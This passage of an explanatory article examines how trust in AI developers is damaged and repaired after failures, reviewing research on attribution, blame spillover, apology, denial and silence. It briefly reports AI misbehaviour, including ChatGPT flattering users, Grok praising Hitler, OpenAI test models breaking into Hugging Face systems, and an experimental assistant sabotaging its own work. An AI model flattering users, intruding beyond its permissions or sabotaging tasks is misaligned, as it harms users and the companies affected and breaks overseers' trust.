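# Trust in AI Developers After Public Failures: Apologies, Rollbacks, Explanations and Promises

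## What it means to trust an AI developer, and what breaks that trust

Trust in an AI developer is the willingness of users, businesses and governments to depend on a company that builds and releases AI models, because they expect it to act well. Public failures strain this trust. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update that made its chatbot, ChatGPT, flatter users and feed their doubts and anger. In July 2025 Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Adolf Hitler in posts on the social network X, according to Burke's *Musk's Grok chatbot at the center of antisemitic scandal* (2025). A year later, models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI technology, according to Fatimah's *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (2026).

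Each of these was a behavioral failure, meaning that an AI system acted in a way its developer did not intend or had said it would prevent. Developers tend to respond with some mix of apology, explanation, withdrawal and promises. Researchers use the term trust repair for any act meant to rebuild trust after a violation. But most of their experiments study apologies from a person, robot or chatbot, so applying the results to a company requires care.

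### The three bases of trust

Studies of robots and chatbots still use a definition of trust from management research. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as the "willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another ...". The trusting party expects the other to do something that matters to it, and accepts the risk whether or not it can watch or control the other. Someone who describes an illness to a chatbot is vulnerable to its developer in this way, because they have something to lose and no practical way to inspect how the company trained the model or what it does with the conversation.

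Trust involves vulnerability, which distinguishes it from predictability and cooperation. If a boss always lashes out at whoever brings bad news, employees can predict the reaction and will avoid bringing any. An employee may also cooperate with an untrustworthy colleague because a powerful manager would punish any harm the colleague did. Similarly, a customer protected by a strict contract and a vigilant regulator could do business with an AI developer while hardly trusting it.

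Mayer and colleagues traced trust to three judgments about the other party. Ability is skill within a particular domain, so a company may be excellent at training models and poor at foreseeing what they will do to a distressed user. Benevolence is the belief that the other party wants to do the truster good, apart from any profit in it. Integrity is the belief that the other party keeps to principles the truster finds acceptable. A company that faithfully pursued profit at any cost would therefore lack integrity in the eyes of anyone who rejected that principle. People judge integrity partly by whether words match deeds, so breaking a promise to fix a fault can damage trust more than the fault alone would.

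The three judgments can vary independently, and a perceived lack of any one can undermine trust. Mayer and colleagues also predicted that integrity would matter most early in a relationship, before the truster has had much chance to observe benevolence. Most people know an AI developer only through its product and the news, and may never get past that early stage. Applying the prediction to them is an extrapolation, because the 1995 article is theoretical and concerns one individual's trust in another inside an organization. Mayer and colleagues also included people's general propensity to trust, which varies, so two people who know equally little about a company can reach opposite verdicts on it.

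### Trust in whom, and trust without reliance

The 1995 definition assumes that the truster sees the other party as acting with a will of its own. A company easily meets that condition because people inside it make decisions, but it is debatable whether a model does. Kox, Hennekens and colleagues argue in *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* that artificial agents have no intentions and that their apparent choices reflect their developers' priorities.

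Someone can trust a model to give correct answers and doubt that its developer would admit a fault. The Collective Intelligence Project, which surveys people around the world every other month, found confidence in chatbots alongside distrust of the companies behind them in its *2025 Global Dialogues Index*. Trust in the industry is a judgment about AI companies as a group, and trust in a regulator is a judgment about whether a public authority would catch what a company missed. Flanders and Nungsari (2026), in *Conditional Values*, warn that trust in a system's competence, trust in technology companies and trust in government regulators are not interchangeable. American survey data from 2023 support this. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, found that people with more trust in government favored AI regulation, while people with more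 trust in AI companies and AI technology were less inclined to support restrictions. A single score for "trust in AI" would have combined attitudes that have opposite relationships to support for regulation.

Reliance differs from trust in that it means using a system or accepting its output. In interviews and think-aloud sessions for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students doubted AI's competence, citing invented facts, shallow reasoning and weak mathematics. They still relied on it heavily because using it did not involve the social barriers that kept them from human experts. Lai, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China*, list other reasons why people use technology they may not trust, including convenience, an employer's orders, the difficulty of switching and the lack of an alternative. Trust and reliance can even move in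 opposite directions across a whole market. Laughlin (2026), in *AI Trust Report 2026* for the polling firm Morning Consult, reported that trust in AI was declining as usage rose. Customers who stay with a developer after a failure may therefore be staying only because they have no better alternative.

### Competence violations and integrity violations

A breach of trust is a competence violation if people attribute it to a lack of skill or knowledge, and an integrity violation if they attribute it to dishonesty or disregard for accepted principles. Fuoli et al. describe integrity violations more narrowly, as deliberate abuse of another's trust for personal gain. A company that hid a defect out of embarrassment and gained nothing from it would meet only the broader definition.

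Both definitions depend on how people interpret an event, so experimenters keep the event the same and vary the reason for it. Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004), in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, filmed actors in a job interview. The applicant, an accountant, was accused of filing a tax return that understated a client's capital gains. In one version she had not known the tax code well enough, and in the other she had understated the gains on purpose, but the return was equally wrong in both.

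Before the main experiment, Kim and colleagues ran a pilot with 71 undergraduates, who rated the applicant just before and just after the accusation. The accusation alone lowered their ratings of her competence and integrity, and their willingness to take a risk on her. Accusations about either competence or integrity lowered both ratings, so the students did not fully separate the two. Kim and colleagues suspected an artifact, because the tape stopped right after the allegation and viewers may have wondered what else was coming.

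A hypothetical case shows how the distinction applies to AI. Suppose a developer updates its chatbot, the chatbot urges some users to stop taking prescribed medicine, and the company withdraws the update three days later. In one version, the company had no test for this kind of advice because nobody had thought to write one. In a second version, a test flagged the behavior a week before release, but managers shipped the update anyway because early users liked it. The harm and the response are the same in both versions, but a promise to add a test addresses the first failure fairly well and the second hardly at all, because in the second the test worked and managers overruled it.

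Outsiders usually see the harm before they learn whether ignorance or neglect caused it, if they ever do. The two can also overlap. A company may lack a test because it didn't foresee the problem or because it chose not to pay for one. The GPT-4o update showed signs of both, since OpenAI had no deployment test for flattery, although some of its expert testers thought the model felt slightly off.

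There is some evidence that how people interpret a failure matters when the agent is a machine. Kox and colleagues sent 44 students, most of them Dutch, on simulated military missions with a virtual soldier or robot that guided them and was supposed to detect explosives. Partway through, a startling but harmless explosion went off a few meters ahead. On a five-point scale, ratings of the guide's ability fell by 1.8 points, about twice as much as ratings of its benevolence and integrity. When the guide then blamed a weak sensor, all three ratings recovered, and benevolence rose from 3.1 to its starting level of 3.8. When it instead said it had picked the quickest route because time was short, ability recovered somewhat, integrity stayed flat and benevolence dropped further, from 3.2 to 2.7. Results were similar for the soldier and the robot.

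The sample was small, and the students were judging a guide they had followed for about twelve minutes, not a corporation. Still, the result shows that dividing trust into competence and integrity leaves something out. The guide that chose speed had not lied, but the students marked it down most for its lack of concern for them. A developer that puts a launch date ahead of its users' safety could expect to lose trust for the same reason.

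### What developers can do afterwards

The corrective acts open to a developer fall into eight types:

- An apology acknowledges responsibility and expresses regret.
- A denial declares the allegation untrue, and so accepts no responsibility.
- Silence, or "reticence" in Ferrin, Kim and colleagues (2007), in *Silence Speaks Volumes*, leaves the question of guilt open and signals no intention to improve.
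- An explanation gives the causes of the failure; a post-mortem is a published account that adds what will change.
- A rollback withdraws a released version of a model and restores an earlier one.
- A corrective promise publicly commits the developer to changing a system or a practice.
- Compensation gives the people harmed money or some other remedy.
- An outside investigation brings in independent fact-finders, such as the research groups METR and Redwood Research that OpenAI (2026) enlisted after the Hugging Face break-in.

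Companies seldom offer an apology, rollback, explanation or promise on its own. Within about a week of the flattering update, OpenAI had rolled it back, explained it and promised new procedures, so if trust recovered afterwards, it would be hard to tell which act caused the recovery. Laboratory experiments can test each act separately, but they replace the company with an actor or a script.

### How researchers measure trust, and what each measure misses

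Among measures of trust, rating scales match the three-part model most closely. Kox and colleagues had participants rate eleven statements, such as "My partner is competent and effective in providing advice", adapted from a questionnaire about a legal advice website. Kim and colleagues asked whether participants would hire a particular accountant and which duties they would give her. These questions come closer to measuring vulnerability, but the participants had no real clients to lose.

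Scales for measuring trust in AI also differ in content. Lai and colleagues compared about a dozen and found that some cover reliability and helpfulness, others cover emotional attachment or faith, and one includes the suspension of critical judgment. Two studies that report a change in "trust" may therefore have measured different things. Lai and colleagues built their own ten-item scale, using survey data from 934 people in China, which covers a system's capability, its responsiveness to the user and its transparency. Privacy and institutional accountability, which are central to trust in a developer, came up in their interviews, but they treated these as surrounding considerations and left them out of the scale.

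Researchers can measure behavior instead of opinion by calculating how often people follow a model's predictions. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) likens this method to counting the code suggestions a programmer accepts. The count is objective, but it doesn't show why people accept the advice. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes that they may do so despite reservations about the system. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out that a person may also put great trust in a system that agrees with them without ever assessing its advice. And a person's choice to accept one answer shows little about their trust in the company that made the model.

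Companies have more data on continued use than on any other measure of trust, but relying on it has all the problems of treating reliance as trust. Conversation logs add detail, though *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cautions that they show what users say next, but mostly not what users privately believe or later decide.

Pollsters can ask about a specific company and reach people who have never used its product. But respondents risk nothing by answering, and their answers about one firm may reflect a general wariness of everyone. Measuring a drop in trust after a failure also requires an earlier poll with the same question. Studies of online discussion can also mix distrust of a company with distrust of its product. *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (2025), a study of Reddit posts, used a single question about trust in AI "models or companies" in its coding guide, so a complaint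 about a wrong answer and a complaint about a dishonest executive could receive the same code.

### Warranted trust

All of these measures can rise without the developer becoming any safer. Warranted trust matches how trustworthy the other party is. Lai and colleagues write that too little trust keeps people from useful tools, while too much leads them to accept false output or disclose sensitive information. They add that superficial explanations and irrelevant citations can create unwarranted trust. Kox and colleagues likewise aim for calibrated rather than maximum trust, and regard a fall in trust after a malfunction as a sensible response to new information.

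*Trust or Check?* (2026) concludes that users should never fully trust AI systems or their creators, and that policymakers should keep checking easy. It uses evolutionary game theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how successful strategies spread through a population. In its model, users and AI creators meet repeatedly, and the creators adapt their conduct to extract as much value from users as they can. A creator whose users never check loses nothing by cutting corners. The result depends on the assumption that creators pursue their own gain, so it will be less convincing to a reader who believes a particular company is benevolent.

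In the hypothetical medical advice case, suppose the managers who overruled the test apologize so well that many users return. On a rating scale, this would look like a successful repair, even though the same managers still decide what to release.

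## How blame for an AI failure reaches the developer and spreads to others

A chatbot that tells people to stop taking their medicine damages trust in its developer only if people connect the advice to the developer. Some will blame the model without thinking about who built it. Others will blame the pharmacy that put the chatbot on its website, or the customers who believed it. Psychologists call these judgments attributions, and they have a fairly clear account of how attributions lower people's opinion of a company after a harmful event. They agree less about whether people judge the company more or less harshly when AI is involved.

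### From an incident to a lower opinion of the company

Once an AI failure becomes public, people look for its cause. Attribution theory, the part of social psychology that studies how people explain events, sorts causes by a few properties. Locus is whether the cause lies inside or outside the party being judged. Controllability is whether that party could have prevented the failure. Stability is whether the cause will persist, and therefore whether the failure is likely to happen again. If a chatbot flatters people because its training rewarded agreement, the cause is internal to the developer, controllable, and stable until the developer changes the training. *When Algorithms Fail* (Srinivasan and Abi, 2021) cites earlier marketing research in which consumers became angry and wanted revenge when they thought a firm was responsible for a harm and could have prevented it.

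People use these answers to decide whether to think less of the developer's ability or its integrity. They can misjudge ability because they guess how hard a task is for a machine from how hard it is for a person. The Marginal Revolution blog post *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) quotes a summary of laboratory experiments in which people inferred too much from AI failures on tasks that humans find easy. A chatbot that miscounts the letters in a word may therefore look generally incompetent, even though the mistake is weak evidence of how well it writes software.

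Torkestani and Mansouri (2026), in *When the Algorithm Becomes the Brand Crisis*, adapt this account to AI. In their theory, the circumstances of an incident shape how people divide responsibility among the AI system, its developer, the deployer, other vendors and the user. That division then affects how people judge each actor's capability, integrity and fairness, and their own relationship with it. The paper also distinguishes an AI incident from an organizational crisis, and a crisis from a scandal. An incident can become a scandal when the public starts to treat it as a moral matter, but many never do.

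In the medicine example, the bad advice is the incident. It becomes a crisis for the developer when hospitals and regulators start to doubt that the company can handle health questions at all. If a leaked memo then shows that managers overruled a failed test, the public may condemn the company's conduct, and the crisis becomes a scandal. The theory is conceptual, and the full sequence remains untested. Torkestani and Mansouri think the evidence supports conclusions about immediate blame and trust better than claims about lasting reputation or market performance.

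### How people divide the blame

*Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, uses legal definitions to decide who did what. The provider, or developer, develops an AI system and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system "under its authority". One company can be both. A social network counts as the deployer of its own chatbot when the chatbot answers people in public, and a company counts as the deployer of its own model when it tests the model before release. By these rules OpenAI was both developer and deployer when its models broke into Hugging Face's systems, so it had no business customer to share the blame with.

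People don't always agree on who is to blame for an AI failure. Jimenez Barreto, Kapuscinski and colleagues (2025), in *Empathic Mirroring Responses to Compensate for AI Chatbot Failures*, showed 58 American consumers a newspaper report about a service company's faulty chatbot. The report offered arguments for blaming the company, the chatbot, its developer or the customers, and the participants reached no consensus. *No One to Blame* (2026) describes how responsibility is spread more thinly as more organizations and teams take part in an AI system, until no single one is clearly answerable. Humanlike qualities make this worse, because people may then blame the AI itself. Philosophers of computing call the difficulty of assigning responsibility among many contributors the problem of many hands. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) points out that institutions could in principle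 hold many or all of the contributors accountable.

Experiments on car crashes offer some evidence about who gets blamed as machines act more independently. In *Who is to blame for crashes involving autonomous vehicles?*, 396 participants divided blame for a collision with a pedestrian among the driver or user, the pedestrian, the vehicle, the manufacturer and the government. When the car was fully autonomous, they put little blame on its user and a lot on the manufacturer and the government. *How Humans Judge Machines*, a book of experiments with 5,904 participants, reports that when organizations delegated work to AI, responsibility tended to move up the chain of command.

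Neither result is about chatbots, but if the pattern carries over, developers will find it harder to blame users as their products change from assistants that answer questions into agents that act unsupervised. However, Zhai found in *Not in Control, but Liable?* that people in China and South Korea still held users of driverless cars responsible for accidents. The participants expected these users to have foreseen what might happen, though they did not think the users had more control over the driving.

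### When people are more lenient because an algorithm erred

Srinivasan and Abi ran a series of experiments in which a company harmed or offended people through a mistake by either an algorithm or an employee. They measured opinions of the company, which makes their work more relevant to developers than studies that measure only opinions of a machine. In a preliminary study, 403 people read about an investment firm. The firm's average rating was 3.63 when a human manager's error had lost customers' money and 4.55 when an algorithm's error had, with higher numbers meaning a better opinion. Among participants who read about no error, ratings did not differ reliably between a firm that used algorithms and one that used employees, so the gap did not come from a general preference for algorithms.

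In another experiment, 157 participants read about an electronics retailer that had run a charity advertisement calling COVID-19 "the Chinese Virus", then apologized and changed the wording. They could donate part of their 150-cent payment to the World Health Organization through the retailer. Participants who had read that an algorithm designed the advertisement gave an average of 20.71 cents, compared with 7.84 cents among those who had read that managers designed it. Donations to a third party measure trust in the retailer only indirectly, but participants gave up their own money to make them.

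To find out why, Srinivasan and Abi had 251 people read about Fiat Chrysler's recall of 4.8 million vehicles with a cruise control defect. On seven-point scales, participants thought an algorithm had less capacity to think and plan than employees did (3.65 against 4.87) and was less responsible for the harm (4.53 against 5.11). They also rated Fiat Chrysler higher when an algorithm was at fault than when employees were (4.59 against 4.17). On balance, they did not shift blame from the algorithm to the company for relying on it. Their view of the algorithm's mental capacities and responsibility partly explained their leniency toward the brand.

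The leniency disappeared when the algorithm seemed more human. Srinivasan and Abi tested this in four experiments with 310 to 400 participants each. They made the algorithm seem more human by giving it a name, describing it as machine learning, having it interact with customers or assigning it a task that called for subjective judgment. The table shows the average opinion of the company or university in each case.

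| What went wrong | Basic algorithm | Person | More humanlike algorithm | Person in the matching condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment losses (humanlike version: an algorithm with the name Charles) | 4.25 | 3.63 | 3.74 | 3.63 |
| Offensive posts in Twitter timelines (machine learning) | 4.76 | 4.20 | 4.21 | 4.20 |
| Misleading fashion advice (interacted with customers) | 3.82 | 3.37 | 3.41 | 3.48 |
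| Wrongful rejection of Asian American university applicants (assessed personality instead of test scores) | 4.46 | 3.99 | 3.76 | 4.28 |

In the first three rows, the company with the more humanlike algorithm did about as badly as one whose employees had erred, and in the last row it did worse. A modern chatbot has all of these features, since it has a name, learns from data, converses and gives opinions on personal matters. So its developer should not count on the leniency people showed toward a basic algorithm.

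The experiments have other limits. Several of the differences only just reached statistical significance, and participants may not have fully accepted that a machine was at fault. In the COVID-19 study, those who read that an algorithm designed the advertisement still rated the error 5.81 out of 7 for being human in origin, compared with 6.29 in the other group.

### When people are harsher because a machine erred

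Other research finds that people judge machines more harshly than humans. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reviews work in which people who watched an adviser make mistakes stopped relying on an algorithm faster than on a human, unless the algorithm could learn. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) describes an experiment by Hong in which 248 people read about car accidents. They consistently blamed a self-driving car more than a human driver, and even more so if the victim died. *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver* (Society for Risk Analysis) reports a similar result for cars that a human supervises, and participants also blamed the manufacturer more than the driver.

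Much of this conflict comes from differences in what the researchers asked. In the adviser studies, participants decided whether to use the algorithm again, which depends on how accurate they expect it to be. In Srinivasan and Abi's scenarios, managers had chosen the algorithm, and participants judged the managers' company. Someone could consistently think that an investment firm deserves less anger for a software error but refuse to let its software handle their savings. A developer could therefore escape much of the blame for a failure and still lose users.

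The type of task matters too, as the university admissions result suggests. People seem to accept an arithmetic mistake from a machine more readily than a bad judgment of someone's character. The effect of the stakes is less certain. Hong's participants became harsher when someone died. In the experiment with 396 people, crash severity did not change how blame varied with the type of vehicle, although participants blamed the government more after severe crashes.

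Blame also depends on what people expected of the AI, and developers help to set those expectations. Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues (2023), in *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust*, attribute people's judgments after accidents to how capable they think the vehicle is. De Freitas (2025), in *Don't Let an AI Failure Harm Your Brand*, a *Harvard Business Review* article for managers, warns that consumers blame companies more for a failure if they overstated what their AI could do. De Freitas adds that people tend to blame the AI first, judge humanized AI more harshly and become outraged at AI programmed to prefer some groups over others. The article's examples include Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot, and an accident involving a Cruise driverless car. If overstatement increases blame, an AI developer that advertises expert-level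 medical knowledge would be blamed more for a medical error than one that had warned users not to rely on its chatbot.

People can put little blame on a machine because they blame someone else instead. Manoli and colleagues discuss a study by Stuart and Kneer in which 513 people read about a decision that put others at risk. When harm followed, participants blamed an AI less than they blamed a human or a corporation that had made the same decision. Stuart and Kneer's explanation is that a bad outcome makes people look for a human to blame, such as the AI's creator. In earlier studies, customers also blamed service robots less than the firms that deployed them. Torkestani and Mansouri suggest that the effect depends on the setting. Using an algorithm sometimes protects a brand, while using a chatbot or robot sometimes leads people to blame the firm behind it. Testing this theory would require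 an experiment that varied the setting and measured blame for every party at once.

### How one failure damages trust in other systems and companies

Spillover is the loss of trust in systems or companies that had no part in a failure. Longoni and colleagues studied it in 13 experiments with 3,724 participants. In the first, 205 people read a news article about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose weekly home care the state had cut from 56 hours to 32. Some read that an algorithm had decided this, and others that a person had. They then rated how likely an algorithm or a person doing the same job in Kentucky was to make wrong calculations. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person.

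That difference equals 0.36 standard deviations, which researchers usually consider small to moderate. It was almost the same in two further experiments on other benefits, at 0.35 in a nationally representative American sample and 0.34 among people with a background in computing or high technology. Longoni and colleagues call the effect algorithmic transference. Every participant in these experiments read about a failure, so the figures measure how much further an algorithm's failure spreads than a person's, not how far trust fell from its original level.

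People generalize more from an algorithm's failure than from a person's because they think algorithms are more alike. In an experiment with 502 people, participants rated the similarity of algorithms in this kind of work at 5.60 and that of human employees at 4.46, a difference of almost one standard deviation. This perception accounted for the extra generalization. Participants also attributed the algorithm's conduct to internal causes more than they did the person's, but that did not explain why they expected other algorithms to fail. Participants who scored well on a 16-question test about AI generalized about as much as those who scored badly.

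The suspicion also affected what people said they would do. Participants who read about an algorithm's failure, rather than a person's, were 0.27 to 0.55 standard deviations less willing to apply for public services in their own state if the state used an algorithm. In a further experiment with 200 people, trust in a second police department was 2.52 out of 7 if it used an algorithm and 4.02 if it used a person. Some of that gap may reflect an existing dislike of algorithms in police work.

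An AI's moral failings also affect how people judge other AIs. In an experiment with 720 people, Manoli and colleagues described an office assistant that deliberately installed malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind. When the assistant was a chatbot, participants rated the likelihood that chatbots in general would act immorally at 3.93 out of 7, compared with 2.74 after a story in which the chatbot behaved normally. When the assistant was human, the misconduct had a similar effect on ratings of human assistants in general. In a second experiment with 684 people, the assistant had a name, Ezal, and participants rated AIs and humans in general. This time the misconduct lowered opinions of AIs as a group but not of humans as a group, even though participants judged Ezal itself less harshly when it was an AI than when it was a human.

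A developer also needs to know whether its rivals' failures will hurt it. Longoni and colleagues tested this by having 299 people read about an algorithm, a person or a brand miscalculating unemployment benefits. Participants thought another algorithm was more likely to fail too (5.14) than another person (4.46) or another brand (4.21). They attributed the brand's failure mostly to human decisions. A failure therefore seems more likely to stay with one company if the public traces it to choices its managers made. A leaked memo about an overruled safety test would tend to hurt only the developer involved, whereas a story about chatbots inventing facts would cast doubt on its competitors too. Longoni and colleagues also cite older research in which scandals spread to rivals if either the company at fault or the subject of the scandal was typical of the industry. By that reasoning, a failure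 at a company as prominent as OpenAI is especially likely to spread.

Emphasizing differences between algorithms can limit the damage. When participants learned that states used different contractors and that their algorithms had little in common, they no longer expected another algorithm to fail more often than another person (4.64 against 4.45, a difference that could be due to chance). The extra suspicion also disappeared if a person would make the final decision in the second state. However, human oversight may not help the company that caused the failure. When Srinivasan and Abi had Fiat Chrysler announce a remedy after an algorithm's error, participants rated the company 4.13 if it promised more human supervision and 4.71 if it promised more technological supervision. So a company whose rival has failed may benefit from mentioning its human reviewers, while the rival might do better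 to describe a technical safeguard.

Longoni and colleagues consider spillover largely unwarranted because government agencies buy or build their systems separately. That argument is weaker for products that share a model. If a dozen businesses run their customer service on one developer's model, a dangerous answer from one of their chatbots is good evidence about the other eleven.

### Blaming the model

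Developers and journalists sometimes describe a failure as something the AI did. According to the headline of Fatimah's report on the Hugging Face break-in, for example, OpenAI said its model "went rogue". *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) acknowledges that it is tempting to talk this way, but argues that the deployer owns the deployment and the model is only a component of it. Organizations decide whether to use a system, how much authority to give it and which risks to accept.

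None of the experiments above had an AI developer call its model's behavior unexpected, so the likely effect of saying so can only be inferred. If nobody could have predicted the behavior, the developer could hardly have prevented it, which makes the failure look less like dishonesty or neglect. But a developer that could not predict the last failure may be unable to predict the next one, so the excuse also makes it look less capable and leaves people expecting another failure.

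The excuse should work best for a narrow fault in a routine task, where the developer can name the cause and show that it is gone. In Kox and colleagues' experiment, for example, students regained some trust in a guide that blamed a weak sensor. The excuse should work worst for a conversational product with a name and personality, since people hold humanlike systems more responsible and punish the company accordingly. It is also weak if the developer had advertised its control over the model or had received warnings. People who expect the passenger in a driverless car to foresee an accident will probably expect at least as much foresight from the company that trained the driving system.

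Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, accept that an AI cannot be morally responsible, and that blaming it can protect the people who designed and deployed it. But they argue that institutions should study such blame for clues about what went wrong. When people say they have no idea how a system works, this points to a lack of transparency. Complaints that the system overruled them suggest that it has taken too much authority from humans, and moral condemnation shows that it crossed a line people care about. These three categories of blame come from an opinion article, and their use in investigations is still a proposal.

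Their main example is a lawsuit against the American health insurer UnitedHealth. Families of deceased patients allege that the company used an algorithm called nH Predict to deny necessary care, knowing that it had a 90% error rate. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says that the algorithm served only as a guide and that human reviewers made every coverage decision. This defense is the reverse of blaming the model. It avoids the appearance that the company lost control, but it makes the company's own staff responsible for the disputed decisions.

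A company can also blame its users, for instance by claiming that they manipulated a chatbot with malicious prompts. Jimenez Barreto and colleagues tested this on 586 Americans, who read about a fictitious airline's chatbot failure. Depending on the version, the news story blamed the airline, the chatbot, the developer or the customers. The airline then denied responsibility and blamed its customers. When it did so without expressing empathy for them, its reputation score was 3.96 out of 7 if the news had also blamed customers and 3.46 if the news had blamed another party. When it did express empathy, the score was about 4.3 whoever the news had blamed. The airline denied responsibility in every version, so the experiment did not test whether admitting fault would have worked better.

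## Apology or denial after competence and integrity violations

A company that answers an accusation can admit fault or deny it, and until 2004 research conflicted on which works better. In some experiments, victims thought better of an offender who apologized and were less likely to retaliate. In others, politicians accused of bribery or sexual misconduct did better if they denied the accusations. Kim and colleagues suspected that both results were right. An apology confirms guilt, which lowers trust, but it also signals an intention to do better, which raises trust. A denial may win the accused the benefit of the doubt, but it gives no sign that anything will change. Kim and colleagues predicted that guilt would matter more when the accusation concerned integrity, and that the prospect of improvement would matter more when it concerned competence.

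### The accountant experiments

Their first experiment used the filmed job interview with the accountant accused of filing an incorrect tax return, either out of ignorance or to cheat deliberately. The 200 participants, 63 undergraduates and 137 graduate business students, played a manager who would hire and supervise her. The recruiter who raised the accusation was repeating what former colleagues had said and had no proof. The accountant then either took responsibility, apologized and said it would not happen again, or denied the accusation, blamed office politics and said the firm had nothing to worry about. Each participant saw one of the four combinations of accusation and response.

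When the job candidate was accused of ignorance, participants rated her integrity at 5.32 out of 7 if she apologized and 4.27 if she denied it. When she was accused of deliberate cheating, they rated it at 2.73 if she apologized and 4.39 if she denied it. Willingness to hire her followed the same pattern with smaller gaps. Apology worked better after a competence violation and denial after an integrity violation, a pattern that later studies tried to reproduce with robots and software.

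The crossover did not appear on every measure. Whether she apologized or denied the accusation made no reliable difference to ratings of her competence or to participants' general willingness to take a risk on her. Apologizing for ignorance therefore made her look more honest but not more skilled. In the pilot study, a separate group rated her competence at 5.64 before the accusation of ignorance and 2.68 just after it. In the main experiment, her competence rating after an apology was 4.56, a partial recovery, but her integrity rating matched the 5.32 that the pilot group gave her before hearing any accusation. If people judge AI developers in a similar way, a developer that admits it had no test for dangerous medical advice may persuade them that it is candid but leave them doubting that it can build a good test.

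### When evidence emerges later

Kim and colleagues ran a second experiment with 444 students to test the effect of later evidence of guilt or innocence. After the interview, participants read that the State Board of Public Accountancy had audited the accountant's files and either cleared her or found her guilty. The table gives average ratings from both experiments on scales from 1 to 7.

| Accusation and later evidence | Integrity after apology | Integrity after denial | Hiring after apology | Hiring after denial |
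|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance, hearsay only | 5.32 | 4.27 | 4.56 | 4.22 |
| Ignorance, found guilty | 4.60 | 2.62 | 4.21 | 2.85 |
| Ignorance, cleared | 5.34 | 5.07 | 5.20 | 5.31 |
| Cheating, hearsay only | 2.73 | 4.39 | 3.57 | 4.45 |
| Cheating, found guilty | 2.63 | 2.72 | 4.07 | 2.82 |
| Cheating, cleared | 3.39 | 5.30 | 4.38 | 5.67 |

When an accountant was accused of cheating, denial worked better than apology if participants had only hearsay to go on, and its advantage was larger if the board cleared her. If the board found her guilty, the advantage disappeared. Participants then rated her integrity similarly whether she had lied or confessed, but they were much less willing to hire her if she had lied. Denying an integrity violation is therefore risky, because its effect depends on what people learn afterwards.

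A false denial is a tempting gamble, because on most measures the guilty accountant lost almost nothing by lying. Kim and colleagues found this troubling and suggested that managers should create stronger incentives for honesty, for instance by trusting people more when they admit guilt. An accused party could also exploit ambiguity about whether the act was intentional, because persuading the audience that it came from ignorance changes which response works.

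A false denial did more damage after an honest mistake than after cheating, because the lie turned a competence violation into an integrity violation. When the board confirmed the accountant's ignorance, her integrity rating was 4.60 if she had admitted it and 2.62 if she had denied it, about the same as for a proven cheat.

AI developers can rarely deny a failure, because users post screenshots of it. They can more easily deny that they knew about the problem beforehand. In the hypothetical medical advice case, the company could claim that no test had flagged the problem. The accountant experiments suggest that this claim would protect its reputation until the memo about the overruled test leaked, and that customers might then be less willing to deal with the company than if it had confessed. Lawsuits, former employees and official inquiries can all expose such memos. If the memo never leaked,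 customers would trust the company more than they should.

### Declining to comment

Companies often neither apologize nor deny the accusation. Their lawyers may advise against an admission, an investigation may be under way, or an answer might expose someone else. Ferrin and colleagues added this response to the accountant interview and showed it to 102 graduate business students. In the new version, the accountant would not say whether the accusation was true or false. She explained that the situation was complex and that the details should stay between her and her former employer.

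Refusing to comment was never the best choice. After the accusation of ignorance, participants rated the job candidate's integrity at 4.17 when she refused to comment, close to the 4.21 for a denial and well below the 4.98 for an apology. After the accusation of cheating, their willingness to hire her was 3.29 when she refused to comment, compared with 3.06 after an apology and 4.29 after a denial. She looked more honest when she refused to comment on cheating than when she confessed to it (3.57 against 2.22), though each of these averages comes from only 17 people. A second experiment, in a different setting and with participants from another country, also supported the prediction that refusing to comment does no better than the less effective of apology and denial.

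Ferrin and colleagues use research on how people form beliefs to explain why refusing to comment does little to repair trust. Spinoza thought that people believe a claim as they understand it, and reject it afterwards only if they have the time and motivation. Experiments by the psychologist Gilbert support this view over Descartes' view that people first understand a claim and then decide whether to accept it. If people believe an accusation as soon as they hear it, a refusal to comment gives them no reason to stop. It neither disputes the guilt, which matters most after an integrity violation, nor offers improvement, which matters most after a competence violation.

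This may be too harsh on a developer in the first hours after a failure. The accountant knew what she had done and would not say, whereas a company whose engineers are still reading the logs may not yet know what happened. Saying "we are investigating, and will publish what we find by Friday" at least implies that an answer is coming. The experiments did not test this kind of temporary silence.

### Why one lie counts for more than one mistake

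Kim and colleagues base their prediction on a theory of how people infer character from behavior. People assume that a skilled person sometimes performs badly, through haste or lack of effort, but that an unskilled person can hardly ever perform well. They therefore treat one success as strong evidence of skill and one failure as only weak evidence against it. People also expect a dishonest person to behave honestly whenever it pays or someone is watching, but they expect an honest person never to cheat, so they give one dishonest act much more weight than one honest act.

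Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, gives a sense of how large the difference can be. The rates below are assumptions chosen to illustrate the reasoning. Suppose a user is 80% confident that a developer is able. Able developers have a serious failure in 10% of releases and unable ones in 40%. After one failure, the user's confidence should be:

(0.8 × 0.10) / (0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.40) = 0.08 / 0.16 = 0.50

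Now suppose the user is also 80% confident that the developer is honest. Honest developers conceal what they know in 1% of incidents, perhaps because an employee panics, and dishonest ones in 30%. After one discovered concealment, confidence in the developer's honesty should be:

(0.8 × 0.01) / (0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.30) = 0.008 / 0.068 ≈ 0.12

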